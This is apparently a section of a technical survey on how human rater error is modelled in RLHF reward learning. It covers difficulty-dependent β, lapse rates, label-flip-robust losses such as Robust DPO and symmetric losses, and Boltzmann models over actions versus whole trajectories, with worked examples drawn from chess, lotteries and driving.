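Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a chatbot's reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because any increasing transformation of the reward leaves the best answer unchanged. They propose replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary binary classifier, and report that it is an effective alternative, based on more than 12,000 training runs.

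Their argument works when a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is weaker for standard RLHF, which also penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. Under the best trade-off, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward / penalty strength), so the size of the gap between rewards matters as well as their order. Suppose one answer beats another 99.75% of the time, the two were equally likely before training, and the penalty strength is 1. Training makes the better answer about 400 times as likely as the other with logit rewards, and about 120 times with probit rewards.

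Some recent reward models drop the fixed error distribution. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the language model assigns each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Unlike a Gumbel error, this distribution can have two peaks, such as when half the raters score an answer very high and half score it very low. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) also learns a distribution of rewards for each answer, using a neural network to set its shape.

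The ordinal model's reported accuracy is 2.9% to 7.4% better than that of earlier reward models. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, against 68.6% for a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion. But the two were built on different language models, so the gain may have little to do with the error distribution. The Bradley-Terry model also did better on two of the four benchmarks, scoring 68.3% against 63.9% on one and 66.7% against 66.1% on the other.

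A more flexible distribution can represent preferences that neither logit nor probit can. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that both models imply strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, break this rule. Independent ratings can reproduce them if their distributions have different shapes. For example, if answer A is rated 2, 4 or 9 with equal chance, B is rated 1, 6 or 8, and C is rated 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each five times out of nine. However, training a chatbot still requires one number per answer, and single numbers always put the three answers in a fixed order.

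## Letting the error rate follow the difficulty of the choice

In logit and probit models, the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. But people also make more mistakes when the options are hard to evaluate, even if that difference stays the same.

### The same two dollars, easy and hard

Suppose someone chooses between two cheques, one worth two dollars more than the other. When the cheques show plain figures, the person picks the smaller one 1% of the time. When each cheque shows a long sum to work out in their head, they pick the smaller one 20% of the time. With rewards in dollars, the β that fits is the logarithm of the odds divided by the gap:

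$$\beta_{\text{plain}} = \frac{\ln 99}{2} \approx 2.3 \qquad\qquad \beta_{\text{sums}} = \frac{\ln 4}{2} \approx 0.69$$

A program that has learned β = 2.3 from the plain cheques will wrongly estimate a gap of about $0.60 between sums, as if the person hardly cared which cheque they got. Fitting one β to an equal mix of both kinds gives 1.07, and the program would estimate a gap of $4.29 between plain cheques and $1.29 between sums.

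The error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A is worth one dollar more than C, B is worth two dollars more than C, and only the comparison between B and C is hard. If people choose A over C 91% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a program with one β ranks A above B. In RLHF, B could be a correct but long proof and A a slightly better-worded greeting. Difficulty also helps flawed proofs, because raters who can't follow a proof miss its mistakes.

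### Chess positions with a known answer

To test whether difficulty raises the error rate, researchers need choices whose true values they know. Agranov and Ortoleva's hard questions don't answer the question, because the lotteries in them were also close in value. Chess endgames are a better test, since programmers have worked out the result of perfect play for essentially every position with six or fewer pieces and stored these results in files called tablebases. Chess engines can evaluate any position, but without that certainty.

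*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used chess tablebases, which list the result of perfect play, to check 24.6 million moves by online players and 880,000 by tournament players. A move counted as a blunder if it worsened the result the player could force, for example by turning a win into a draw. On 600,000 online moves, half of them blunders, a program given only features of the position distinguished blunders from other moves with 75% accuracy. The players' ratings alone gave 55%, and the time left on the clock alone gave 53%. Adding either to the features of the position didn't improve the accuracy.

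One feature, the share of legal moves that are blunders, predicted blunders with 73% accuracy by itself. Raising that share by 0.2 affected the blunder rate more than a 600-point rating gap, at which the weaker player almost always loses.

This is weaker evidence against the Boltzmann model than it looks, because the model also predicts more blunders when more of the moves are bad. Suppose a position has $n$ legal moves, of which $b$ are blunders, and each safe move is $c$ times as likely as each blunder. The blunder rate is then

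$$\frac{b}{c\,(n-b) + b}$$

which is the Boltzmann formula with two levels of reward and with β times the gap equal to ln c. Anderson and colleagues found that this formula reproduces the general shape of the data, with $c$ about 15 for online players and about 100 for tournament players.

The better evidence comes from positions with the same $n$ and $b$, for which the formula predicts the same blunder rate. Among these positions, features of the opponent's possible replies still predicted blunders with 70% accuracy on average. When only one move was safe, players blundered more often if the opponent could easily go wrong after the blunder, perhaps because such a blunder is harder to recognise. Some of this may still reflect the reward gap, since turning a win into a draw and turning a win into a loss both count as blunders.

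Anderson and colleagues also found a few common positions in which stronger players blundered more than weaker ones. This can't happen if each player has a single β that rises with skill. Players blundered more on moves they had thought about longer, even in the same position. Response time is therefore a rough sign of difficulty, and it is easy to record when people rate answers.

In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2024) measured the difficulty of each move separately. Their main measure was depth, the number of moves to checkmate if both sides play their best. To check this measure, they asked 3,966 online players whether a highlighted move was winning, drawing or losing. Increasing depth by one standard deviation, about 14 moves, added 9 percentage points to the error rate.

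Salant and Spenkuch then analysed about 227 million endgame choices by experienced players on the website Lichess. A winning move had a 16.7% chance of being chosen on average, and a one-standard-deviation increase in depth lowered that by 13.9 percentage points. Losing moves had a 0.5% chance on average, and the same increase raised it by about 0.2 percentage points. They also compared moves of equal depth that left the opponent with different numbers of replies, because players may simply like to win quickly. The effects had the same signs.

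Six-piece tablebases cover only chess positions with six or fewer pieces. For positions with more pieces, *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) measures difficulty by how long an engine takes to search 21 moves deep.

### Why a noisier option isn't always the answer

An obvious fix is to give each option its own error, larger for options that are hard to evaluate, and still assume that people pick the option with the highest total. If three options are equally good and their errors are alike, each gets a third of the choices. If one option's error is much larger than the others', its total is nearly always far above or far below both of theirs, so it gets close to half. Under this model, an option that is harder to evaluate should take choices away from options that are just as good.

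Salant and Spenkuch found instead that when one winning move was harder to evaluate, players chose the other winning moves more often. They tested the pick-the-highest model on 61,337 players with at least a thousand decisions each, and rejected it for more than 80% of them at the 5% significance level.

Their alternative is satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. The person looks at the options one at a time, in random order, and takes the first whose estimated value passes some threshold. If none passes, they take the last one. With two options this gives

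$$P(a) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_a - p_b}{2}$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the chances that each option's estimate passes. Take two equally good answers, and suppose the simple one passes 95% of the time and the complicated one 70%. People pick the complicated one 37.5% of the time. If both answers are bad, and the simple one passes 5% of the time and the complicated one 30%, people pick the complicated one 62.5% of the time. A probit with a separate noise level for each answer predicts 50% in both cases, and a Boltzmann model fitted to these choices would credit simplicity, or complexity, with reward.

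Most of these games were fast, and the median move took one second. But the result had the same sign in games where each player could expect at least 25 minutes, so time pressure alone doesn't explain it. Testing raters on pairs of equally good answers that differ in length would show whether they do the same.

### Lotteries that are hard to compare

Enke and Shubatt (2023) ran a similar test with money lotteries in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*. They paid people a fixed bonus for picking the lottery with the higher average payout, so each problem had a known right answer. They used the error rates on 2,220 problems to build an index that predicts how often people will choose the wrong lottery from any pair.

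The most important feature in the index is how different the two lotteries are beyond their difference in average payout. To measure it, Enke and Shubatt take the area between the lotteries' cumulative distributions and subtract the gap in average payouts. If the choice is between a certain $52 and a certain $50, the area and the gap are both 2, so the excess is zero. If the choice is between an even chance of $104 or nothing and a certain $50, the gap is still 2 but the area is 52, so the excess is 50.

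They applied the index to about a million choices in 11,000 problems where people could follow their own taste for risk. In the most complex problems, people picked the lottery with the lower average payout more often than in the least complex ones, and more often changed their choice when a problem was repeated. Both rates rose by 35 to 39 percentage points. The index explained 1.8 to 12.4 times as much of the variation in these and other signs of error as did the closeness of the lotteries' values, estimated with prospect theory, the leading psychological model of choice under risk.

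The simplest repair is to let β fall with the difficulty of the question. One way to write it is

$$\beta(c) = \beta_0\, e^{-\kappa c}$$

where $c$ is a difficulty score and κ sets how fast β falls. If plain cheques have $c = 0$ and sums have $c = 1$, the two error rates in the cheque example give β₀ = 2.3 and κ = 1.2. When Enke and Shubatt let the noise in a logit depend on their index, which takes one extra parameter, the model's fit improved by 14%. That was more than they gained from all the extra parameters of prospect theory combined.

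Ignoring difficulty can also make people appear to have tastes they don't. Suppose someone who cares only about average payouts chooses between a complicated lottery worth $22 on average and a guaranteed $20. They pick the lottery 80% of the time, and a model with β fixed at 2.3 infers that it is worth only $20.60 to them, so they look risk-averse. If the lottery is worth $18 on average, they pick it 20% of the time, and the same model infers $19.40, so they look risk-seeking.

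Enke and Shubatt also asked people how likely they thought they were to have made a mistake, a measure of what economists call cognitive uncertainty (Enke and Graeber, 2023). An index built from the answers closely matched the one built from actual errors, and both predicted how unsure people felt about their own lottery choices. Raters could answer the same question after each comparison with little extra effort. But felt difficulty may not match actual difficulty as well for text as it does for lotteries, because a fluent wrong answer can seem easy to judge.

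### Difficulty can bias people as well as make them noisy

A lower β brings choices closer to 50–50, but the better option always remains more likely to be chosen. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) reports errors that tend to go in one direction. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter paid the average of all the boxes, which was a guaranteed $22.50 in this example.

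A mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other than its average is a mistake. Yet people tended to value the mirror with 10 full boxes above its average and the mirror with 90 full boxes below it, much as they did with the lotteries. People who did this more with mirrors also did it more with lotteries. The main version had 184 participants, and Oprea got similar results with an easier calculation and with university students who had more training and higher pay.

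Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) dispute this finding in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They reanalysed the data and attribute the match between mirrors and lotteries to the 75% of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions. They say these participants preferred a plainly worse option 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Oprea replies in *Oprea response to Banki et al* that the link between a person's mirror errors and lottery errors is about as strong among those who made no training errors.

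If Oprea is right, letting β depend on difficulty fixes only part of the problem, and an analyst would also need a term for the direction of the bias. The critics argue that confusing instructions can produce the same pattern, so it is worth checking that raters have understood their guidelines. Enke and Shubatt found that most of the variation in errors between their problems came from noise, so changing β is a reasonable first step.

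### A β that varies with the state

For demonstrations, difficulty may depend on where the person is. A driver may be precise on a motorway and clumsy in a tight car park. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives each state $s$ its own β, so that a trajectory ξ has probability

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s \in \xi} \beta(s)\, r(s)\Big)$$

and writes both β(s) and r(s) as weighted sums of the same features of the state, such as speed or distance to a wall.

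As with a single β, only the product of β(s) and r(s) affects the probabilities. If we swap the two lists of weights, every trajectory keeps its probability, so we can't tell from one person's data which list is the reward. Lerner solves this by observing several people who share a goal but differ in skill, since the reward is then the list they have in common.

This works only if the features overlap enough between states. If every state has a feature of its own, we can double the reward of one state and halve everyone's β there without changing any prediction. The data then show how people's skills compare in each state, but not how good the state is. We have to rule this out by assumption, for instance by letting skill depend on only a few features.

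The formula can also make people more likely to choose a bad option because they are unskilled at it. Suppose an icy road has reward −10 and β = 0.1, and a clear but slow road has reward −2 and β = 1. Reward times β is −1 for the icy road and −2 for the clear one, so the model predicts that the driver will take the icy road 2.7 times as often. The driver's low skill on ice, represented by the low β, reduces the effect of the danger on the choice, whereas a driver who knew they were bad on ice would avoid that road.

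Lerner planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing the cooking game Overcooked, but didn't run them. The only result comes from simulated trajectories on a small grid, where the method recovered the weights used to generate them. This evidence isn't enough to justify adopting the model.

### A separate noise level for each answer

Reward models for chatbots can do something similar by predicting an average reward $m$ and a noise level $s$ for each answer. This is Thurstone's general formula with independent errors, so answer A's chance of beating answer B depends on the gap $m_A - m_B$ divided by the combined noise $\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}$.

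*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the noise to represent disagreement between raters. A Bradley-Terry model can represent a split vote only by moving the two rewards closer together, but this model can also raise the noise.

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons leave the scale undetermined, as in the Boltzmann model, but here the scale includes the noise, so multiplying every $m$ and every $s$ by the same positive number changes no prediction. Since raters only compare answers to the same question, the multiplier can also differ from question to question. We therefore can't tell from comparisons whether a question has large differences in quality and confused raters or small differences and careful raters.

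Win rates can't always determine the noise within a question either, much as they can't determine the correlations in Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' probit. If A beats B 80% of the time, the gap between them could be 0.84 with a combined noise of 1, or 2 with a combined noise of 2.4. A question with fewer than four answers has fewer win rates than unknowns.

Fang and colleagues add labels for single answers, which they call anchors. Each label records whether an answer's quality passes a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances of passing each, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

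$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad m = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

In this example, the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent" are 0 and 2. If 84% of raters call an answer acceptable and 16% call it excellent, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so its average is $m = 1$ and its noise is $s = 1$. If the figures for another answer are 69% and 31%, its average is also 1 but its noise is 2. Direct comparisons between the two answers would split evenly and reveal neither their averages nor their noise.

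The method did well on four datasets whose raters had often disagreed. With a small Llama model trained on one of them, HelpSteer3, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 79.4% for Bradley-Terry, 78.7% for the two-number model without anchors, and 79.9% to 83.8% with anchors, depending on where the labels came from. But with another dataset, MultiPref, and a different benchmark, one of the anchored models scored 58.2%, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%.

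These results support adding labels more than they support modelling the noise. Fang and colleagues made the anchors from the scores of an existing reward model or of DeepSeek language models acting as judges, not from human ratings, and split the scores at two cutoffs. The Bradley-Terry baselines did not have this information, so some of the gain may come from copying a stronger judge. The judge also gives each answer a single score, so the anchors carry no direct information about how much people disagree about that answer.

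The noise estimates still helped when a system generated several answers and kept the best. Subtracting a noise penalty from each answer's average score led to better choices, as judged by a separate reward model used as the standard. The penalty is a sensible precaution, but it also lowers the scores of good answers that are hard to judge, which the Boltzmann model already undervalues.

### Data that can separate difficulty from weak preference

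Repeating a comparison doesn't show whether the options are close in reward or the question is hard. Someone who picks A 80% of the time will contradict themselves on 32% of repeats in either case. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs data in which the reward gap stays the same while the difficulty changes, or in which something other than the comparison determines the gap.

| Extra data | What it determines | What it relies on |
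|---|---|---|
| The same pair in an easy and a hard format | How much β falls in the hard format | The format doesn't change what the options are worth |
| Questions with known answers, at several levels of difficulty | β as a function of difficulty | Errors on these questions predict errors on the others |
| An easy comparison of each option with a third | The gap in the hard comparison, in units of the easy one | Equal β in the two easy comparisons, and independent errors |
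| Ratings of single answers against two thresholds | The average and the noise of each answer | Raters apply the thresholds in the same way |
| Several people with one goal | The reward weights, if the features allow it | The people really do share the goal |

The method in the third row needs only comparisons. If A beats C 91% of the time and C beats B 91% of the time, and both comparisons are easy, the odds multiply to about 100 to 1, so A should beat B 99% of the time. If A beats B only 80% of the time, the direct comparison is probably hard. Circular preferences could also produce the shortfall, so the analyst should check whether the shortfall is larger for long or technical answers.

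For chatbot ratings, the method in the second row is often the most practical. An analyst can mix in comparisons where one answer is known to be wrong, such as maths solutions of different lengths, and measure how the error rate grows with length. Using the result for other ratings assumes that it carries over to comparisons with no known answer. Enke and Shubatt make the same assumption when they apply an index from questions about average payouts to questions of taste. It is most plausible when both kinds of question are difficult in the same way, so error rates on maths solutions will be of little use for estimating how hard it is to judge a poem.

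## Allowing for lapses, slips and rare large errors

Lowering β for hard questions doesn't account for mistakes on easy ones. Raters sometimes click the wrong button or stop reading, and the Boltzmann model can't represent such errors because it makes every mistake less likely as the reward gap grows.

### What one slip does to the fit

Suppose a rater with a true β of 1 makes 100 comparisons, all between answers 8 units apart in reward. The model gives each wrong pick a chance of about 1 in 3,000, so it expects a perfect score 97% of the time. If the rater's finger slips once, the β that best fits the 99 correct picks is

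$$\hat\beta = \frac{\ln 99}{8} \approx 0.57$$

and the predicted accuracy at a gap of 1 falls from 73% to 64%. The probit, with its thinner tails, falls from 72% to 61%.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. If a rater slips once in every 100 comparisons, the fitted β will still be 0.57 after 10,000 comparisons, with a much narrower margin of error around that wrong value. Harder comparisons help only partly. If we add 100 comparisons at a gap of 1, and the rater gets the expected 73 right, the fitted β rises to 0.73.

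### The lapse model

The usual repair assumes that the person answers at random on a fixed fraction ℓ of occasions, called the lapse rate, and follows the Boltzmann model the rest of the time:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1-\ell}{1+\exp(-\beta(r_A-r_B))} + \frac{\ell}{2}$$

However large the gap, the person still picks the worse option with probability at least ℓ/2. With a lapse rate of 2% and a β of 1, the model predicts about one error in the 100 easy comparisons, which matches the data. But every β above 1 predicts almost the same number, and even a β of 0.57 predicts only two. Once we allow for lapses, the easy comparisons therefore provide very little information about β, and we have to estimate it from the hard ones. Adding the 100 comparisons at a gap of 1 gives a fitted β of 1.02.

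A lapse rate of 2% is realistic for careful people. Four students in Zurich varied their choice between 98 tokens and 103. If each of them slipped once, about 1% of the group's 412 answers to that question were wrong. That implies a lapse rate of 2%, because a random pick between two options is wrong half the time.

The model has long been common in research on perception. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) gives the example of an observer detecting a faint visual signal in six blocks of 50 trials. On the last trial of the block with the strongest signal, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. That one answer cuts the fitted slope, which plays the role of β, from 1.045 to 0.560. If the lapse rate is free to vary, the fitted slope is 1.062.

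They then simulated observers who missed up to 5% of even the strongest signals. Fits that ignored lapses underestimated the slope by up to 30%, and the bias was as large with 960 trials as with 120. Fixing the miss rate at a plausible value worked only when that value was within about one percentage point of the true rate, so they recommend estimating the rate within narrow limits. They set the upper limit at 6% misses, or a 12% lapse rate if the observer guesses, and suggest that anyone above it should be encouraged or replaced.

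Economists call this kind of error a tremble. Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the Presence of a Tremble in Economic Experiments*, define it as a decision made completely at random. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used a special case of the lapse model with an infinite β, in which people have a constant chance of reporting the wrong preference on any question and make no other errors.

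Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, compared that constant chance of error with normally distributed noise. They used the choices of 80 people who each answered 100 questions about lotteries on two occasions, and fitted each person separately under nine theories of preference. Each error model fitted many people better than the other did, and they concluded that looking for one model to suit everybody would be seriously misleading. They didn't test a mixture of the two, which the lapse model provides.

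### Lapses that are not inattention

The lapse model treats these errors as accidents that carry no information. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence against this in rats. The rats heard clicks, saw flashes, or both, and earned water for reporting correctly whether the events came faster or slower than 12.5 per second. Their lapse rate was 21% with clicks, 17% with flashes and 6% with both.

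Slips in moving to the chosen port should be equally common in all three conditions, so they would not explain the difference. Inattention could, because clicks and flashes together are harder to miss. To test this, the researchers kept both signals but set the flashes at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to be much help. The combination was just as noticeable, yet the rats lapsed more often. In another test, they gave 50% more water for one of the two answers. Lapses became rarer on trials where that answer was correct and stayed the same on the others, whereas an inattentive rat that was guessing would have changed its behaviour on both.

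Pisupati and colleagues propose that the rats were still unsure which action gave the larger reward and sometimes tried the other one to find out. In their model, the rat's final choice follows the Boltzmann formula, with the expected amounts of water as rewards and a β that falls as uncertainty rises. Because the difference in water is limited, the probability of choosing the better action never reaches 1, and the remaining errors look like lapses. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* reports consistent evidence from two monkeys, which lapsed most in the sessions where the outcome of one choice most affected the next.

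The reward tests used only three to five rats each, and the animals learned after every trial whether they had earned anything. Chatbot raters usually get no such feedback, so they have little to gain by exploring. But the results show that lapse rates can depend on the type of question and on the reward for a correct answer. Assuming a single lapse rate for all conditions made the rats look better at combining sight and sound than is theoretically possible.

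### Telling a lapse rate from a low β

At a single reward gap, lapses and a low β are impossible to tell apart. Someone who picks the better option 90% of the time at a gap of 4 might have a β of 0.55 and never lapse, or a β of 1 and a lapse rate of 17%.

| Reward gap | β = 0.55, no lapses | β = 1, 17% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 69% |
| 2 | 75% | 82% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 91% |

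The two explanations differ most at large gaps, where accuracy levels off if the person lapses and keeps rising if they don't. An analyst therefore needs some pairs that are almost impossible to get wrong, and some harder pairs to determine β. The lapse rate is twice the error rate on the easy pairs.

Lapses are rare, so estimating their rate takes many pairs. A rater with a 2% lapse rate has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 easy pairs. With 1,000 pairs, pooled over raters if necessary, the standard error of the estimated lapse rate is about 0.6 percentage points. Wichmann and Hill warn that the lapse rate is usually poorly estimated, and say that its purpose in the fit is to remove bias from the slope.

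The easy pairs used to measure lapses should look like the rest of the task. In Pisupati and colleagues' experiments, rats made almost no errors when a light showed them where the water was, even though they lapsed often on ordinary trials. Raters who recognise an attention check may also make fewer errors on it than on ordinary pairs, and the checks would then underestimate their lapses.

Showing raters the easy pairs they got wrong a second time helps to identify the cause. A slip should rarely recur, so a second wrong answer suggests that the rater misunderstood the task or values something the analyst missed.

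Even when the rewards are unknown, comparing win rates across pairs can provide some evidence of lapses. Suppose A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time. The Boltzmann model predicts that A beats C 97% of the time, but with a 10% lapse rate the figure would be 93%. Difficulty can cause a similar shortfall, but lapses should lower the win rate on every lopsided pair, including those that are easy to judge.

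Moffatt and Peters adapt three standard statistical tests to check whether a dataset contains trembles, or lapses. One is the likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit with and without lapses. Because a lapse rate can't be negative, the usual p-value for this test is twice as large as it should be in large samples.

### Heavy-tailed curves

Another way to allow large errors is to replace the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly. Zhang and Ying list the Cauchy model among the established alternatives. It is a random utility model whose errors follow the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. For two options it gives

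$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{s}\right)$$

where $s$ sets the size of the errors. The table shows how often each model expects the worse option to win, with $s$ chosen so that the Cauchy model matches the logit at a gap of 1.

| Reward gap | Logit, β = 1 | Logit with 2% lapses | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.4% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.7% | 16.3% |
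| 4 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 1 in 9 million | 1.0% | 2.2% |

The Cauchy model predicts far more upsets than one slip in 100. If we fit it to the 99 correct picks at a gap of 8, it predicts 92% accuracy at a gap of 1, when the true figure is 73%. This error is larger than the logit's and in the opposite direction. The Cauchy model is suitable if large misjudgements become rarer only slowly as the gap grows. The lapse model is better for slips, whose frequency doesn't depend on the gap.

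The training losses of both models are no longer convex in the rewards, so a fitting program can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. The Cauchy distribution isn't log-concave, so the ranking guarantee from Alovisetti and colleagues doesn't cover it.

### Wrong labels in preference data

Machine-learning researchers usually describe the same problem as label flipping, where each recorded preference has a chance ε of being the reverse of the true one. If $p$ is the Boltzmann probability of the recorded choice, the chance of recording it is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. This is the lapse model with ℓ = 2ε, because a random answer matches the true preference half the time. Christiano et al. (2017), an early paper on RLHF, assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, a flip rate of 5%.

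Training on this probability reduces the effect of an implausible answer on the fitted rewards. With a flip rate of 1%, the gradient from a wrong pick at a gap of 8 is about 3% as large as under the ordinary logistic loss.

A second method, Robust DPO, corrects the DPO loss for a known flip rate. Write $L(w, l)$ for the ordinary loss on a pair, where $w$ is the answer recorded as preferred and $l$ is the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected version as

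$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true labels. But on any single pair, the second term keeps pushing the model to widen the gap, however certain the model already is. With a flip rate of 10%, the push toward the recorded preference never falls below about an eighth of the maximum under ordinary DPO, even if the label is wrong.

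The guide says that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation. How often raters disagree is a poor estimate of the flip rate, because the Boltzmann model already accounts for disagreement on close calls. A rater with a β of 1 who never lapses picks the worse answer 27% of the time at a gap of 1. An analyst who entered 27% as the flip rate would get a corrected preference of 100% and an infinite gap.

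A third method doesn't need the flip rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $L(z) + L(-z)$ is a constant $K$, where $z$ is the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. One example is the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^z)$. If labels flip at random, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)L(z) + \varepsilon L(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)L(z) + \varepsilon K$$

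so for any flip rate below one half, the same rewards minimize it with or without the flips.

However, these losses preserve only the order of the rewards. The sigmoid loss is lowest when the reward gap between A and B is infinite, whether A beats B in 60% of comparisons or 99%. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct order is enough for training to improve on the original chatbot, but the improvement may be much smaller than the best possible, since standard RLHF also depends on the size of the gaps.

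They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the UltraFeedback dataset after randomly flipping some labels. The table shows how often a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 60.4% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 58.3% | 58.1% | 63.5% |
| 40% | 55.5% | 55.2% | 60.7% |

Robust DPO did no better than DPO even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. The sigmoid loss was already three points ahead before they flipped any labels, so a large part of its advantage does not come from the added errors.

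Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) flipped labels using an artificial rule based on features such as answer length. On the HH_Golden dataset, flipping 10% of the labels cut the win rate of a small DPO-trained model from 87% to 34%. Their method, FA-DPO, adds a flip rate to the Bradley-Terry model, as the lapse model does, but uses features like answer length to estimate a separate rate for each pair. With the same flips, FA-DPO had a win rate of 89%.

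That test favours the method, because the rule that flipped the labels had the same mathematical form as the model used to detect them. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO even predicted preferences more accurately with 40% of labels flipped (70.8%) than with 10% (67.2%), which suggests that the flips were easy to recognise. A rater's accidental slip can't be recognised from the text in this way. In the test closest to ordinary data, with no added flips, FA-DPO predicted preferences on UltraFeedback more accurately than DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but its answers won no more often. When the size of a reward model's gaps matters, measuring a single lapse rate on easy pairs is a simpler first step than estimating a flip rate for every pair.

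## Placing the noise on actions or on whole trajectories

Someone driving across town makes hundreds of small choices, unlike a rater, who makes one per question. To apply the Boltzmann model to the drive, an analyst has to decide whether to treat the person as choosing each turn or the entire route. The two approaches can give different predictions even with the same rewards and the same β.

### Three models for a sequence

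Write $r(s,a)$ for the reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The action-level model applies the Boltzmann formula separately in every state:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward of the action plus the most the person could expect to collect afterwards. The model therefore assumes that people make mistakes now but judge each action as if they would make none later. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) also describes a self-consistent version, which replaces $Q^*$ with the reward the person can expect given their later mistakes.

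The trajectory-level model applies the formula once, to the total reward of the whole sequence τ:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The soft Bellman model returns to one action at a time, but values the future differently:

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_a \exp\big(\beta Q(s,a)\big), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

$$P(a \mid s) = \exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)$$

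The expectation is an average over the possible next states $s'$. The ordinary Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to find the best action, has the highest $Q$ in place of $V$. The soft value $V$ is always larger than the highest $Q$ when there is more than one action.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive these equations from the principle of maximum causal entropy. Suppose we know how much of each feature, such as distance or time on motorways, a driver accumulates on average. Many policies (rules that give the probability of each action in each state) would produce the same averages, and the principle is to use the one whose actions are most random, as measured by causal entropy. The entropy is "causal" because each action can depend only on what has already happened. When the reward is a weighted sum of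 the features, the best-fitting weights are the ones whose policy reproduces the driver's averages. Fitting the weights requires solving the soft Bellman equation again for every set tried.

### One road on the left, three on the right

Suppose a traveller comes to a fork where left leads to a single road and right leads to another fork with three roads, and all four routes are equally good. The action-level model gives left a probability of 1/2, because the best route on each side is worth the same. The trajectory-level model gives left 1/4, because it assigns equal probability to each of the four routes. The soft Bellman model also gives left 1/4, because the combined value of the three roads on the right is (ln 3)/β higher than the value of the road on the left.

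That extra value is a reward for having many continuations, even when the additional ones are bad. The last row of this table, which gives the probability of going left at β = 1, shows this.

| What lies to the right | Action-level | Action-level, self-consistent | Trajectory-level and soft Bellman |
|---|---|---|---|
| One road, as good as the left | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three roads, all as good as the left | 50% | 50% | 25% |
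| One road as good, two worse by 1 | 50% | 60% | 37% |

In the last row, the two bad roads don't affect the traveller's choice under the action-level model. They make the traveller less likely to head towards them under its self-consistent version, because the traveller might take one by mistake, and more likely to do so under the soft Bellman model.

Using the wrong model changes the inferred reward. If travellers go left half the time, a program that assumes the soft Bellman model will infer that the left road is better than each of the others by (ln 3)/β, or about 1.1/β. If they go left a quarter of the time, a program that assumes the action-level model will infer that the left road is worse by the same amount. The error grows with the number of forks ahead. Ten two-way forks in a row give 1,024 routes, and the soft Bellman model values them at 6.9/β more than a single road that is just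 as good.

### Whether extra options are worth anything

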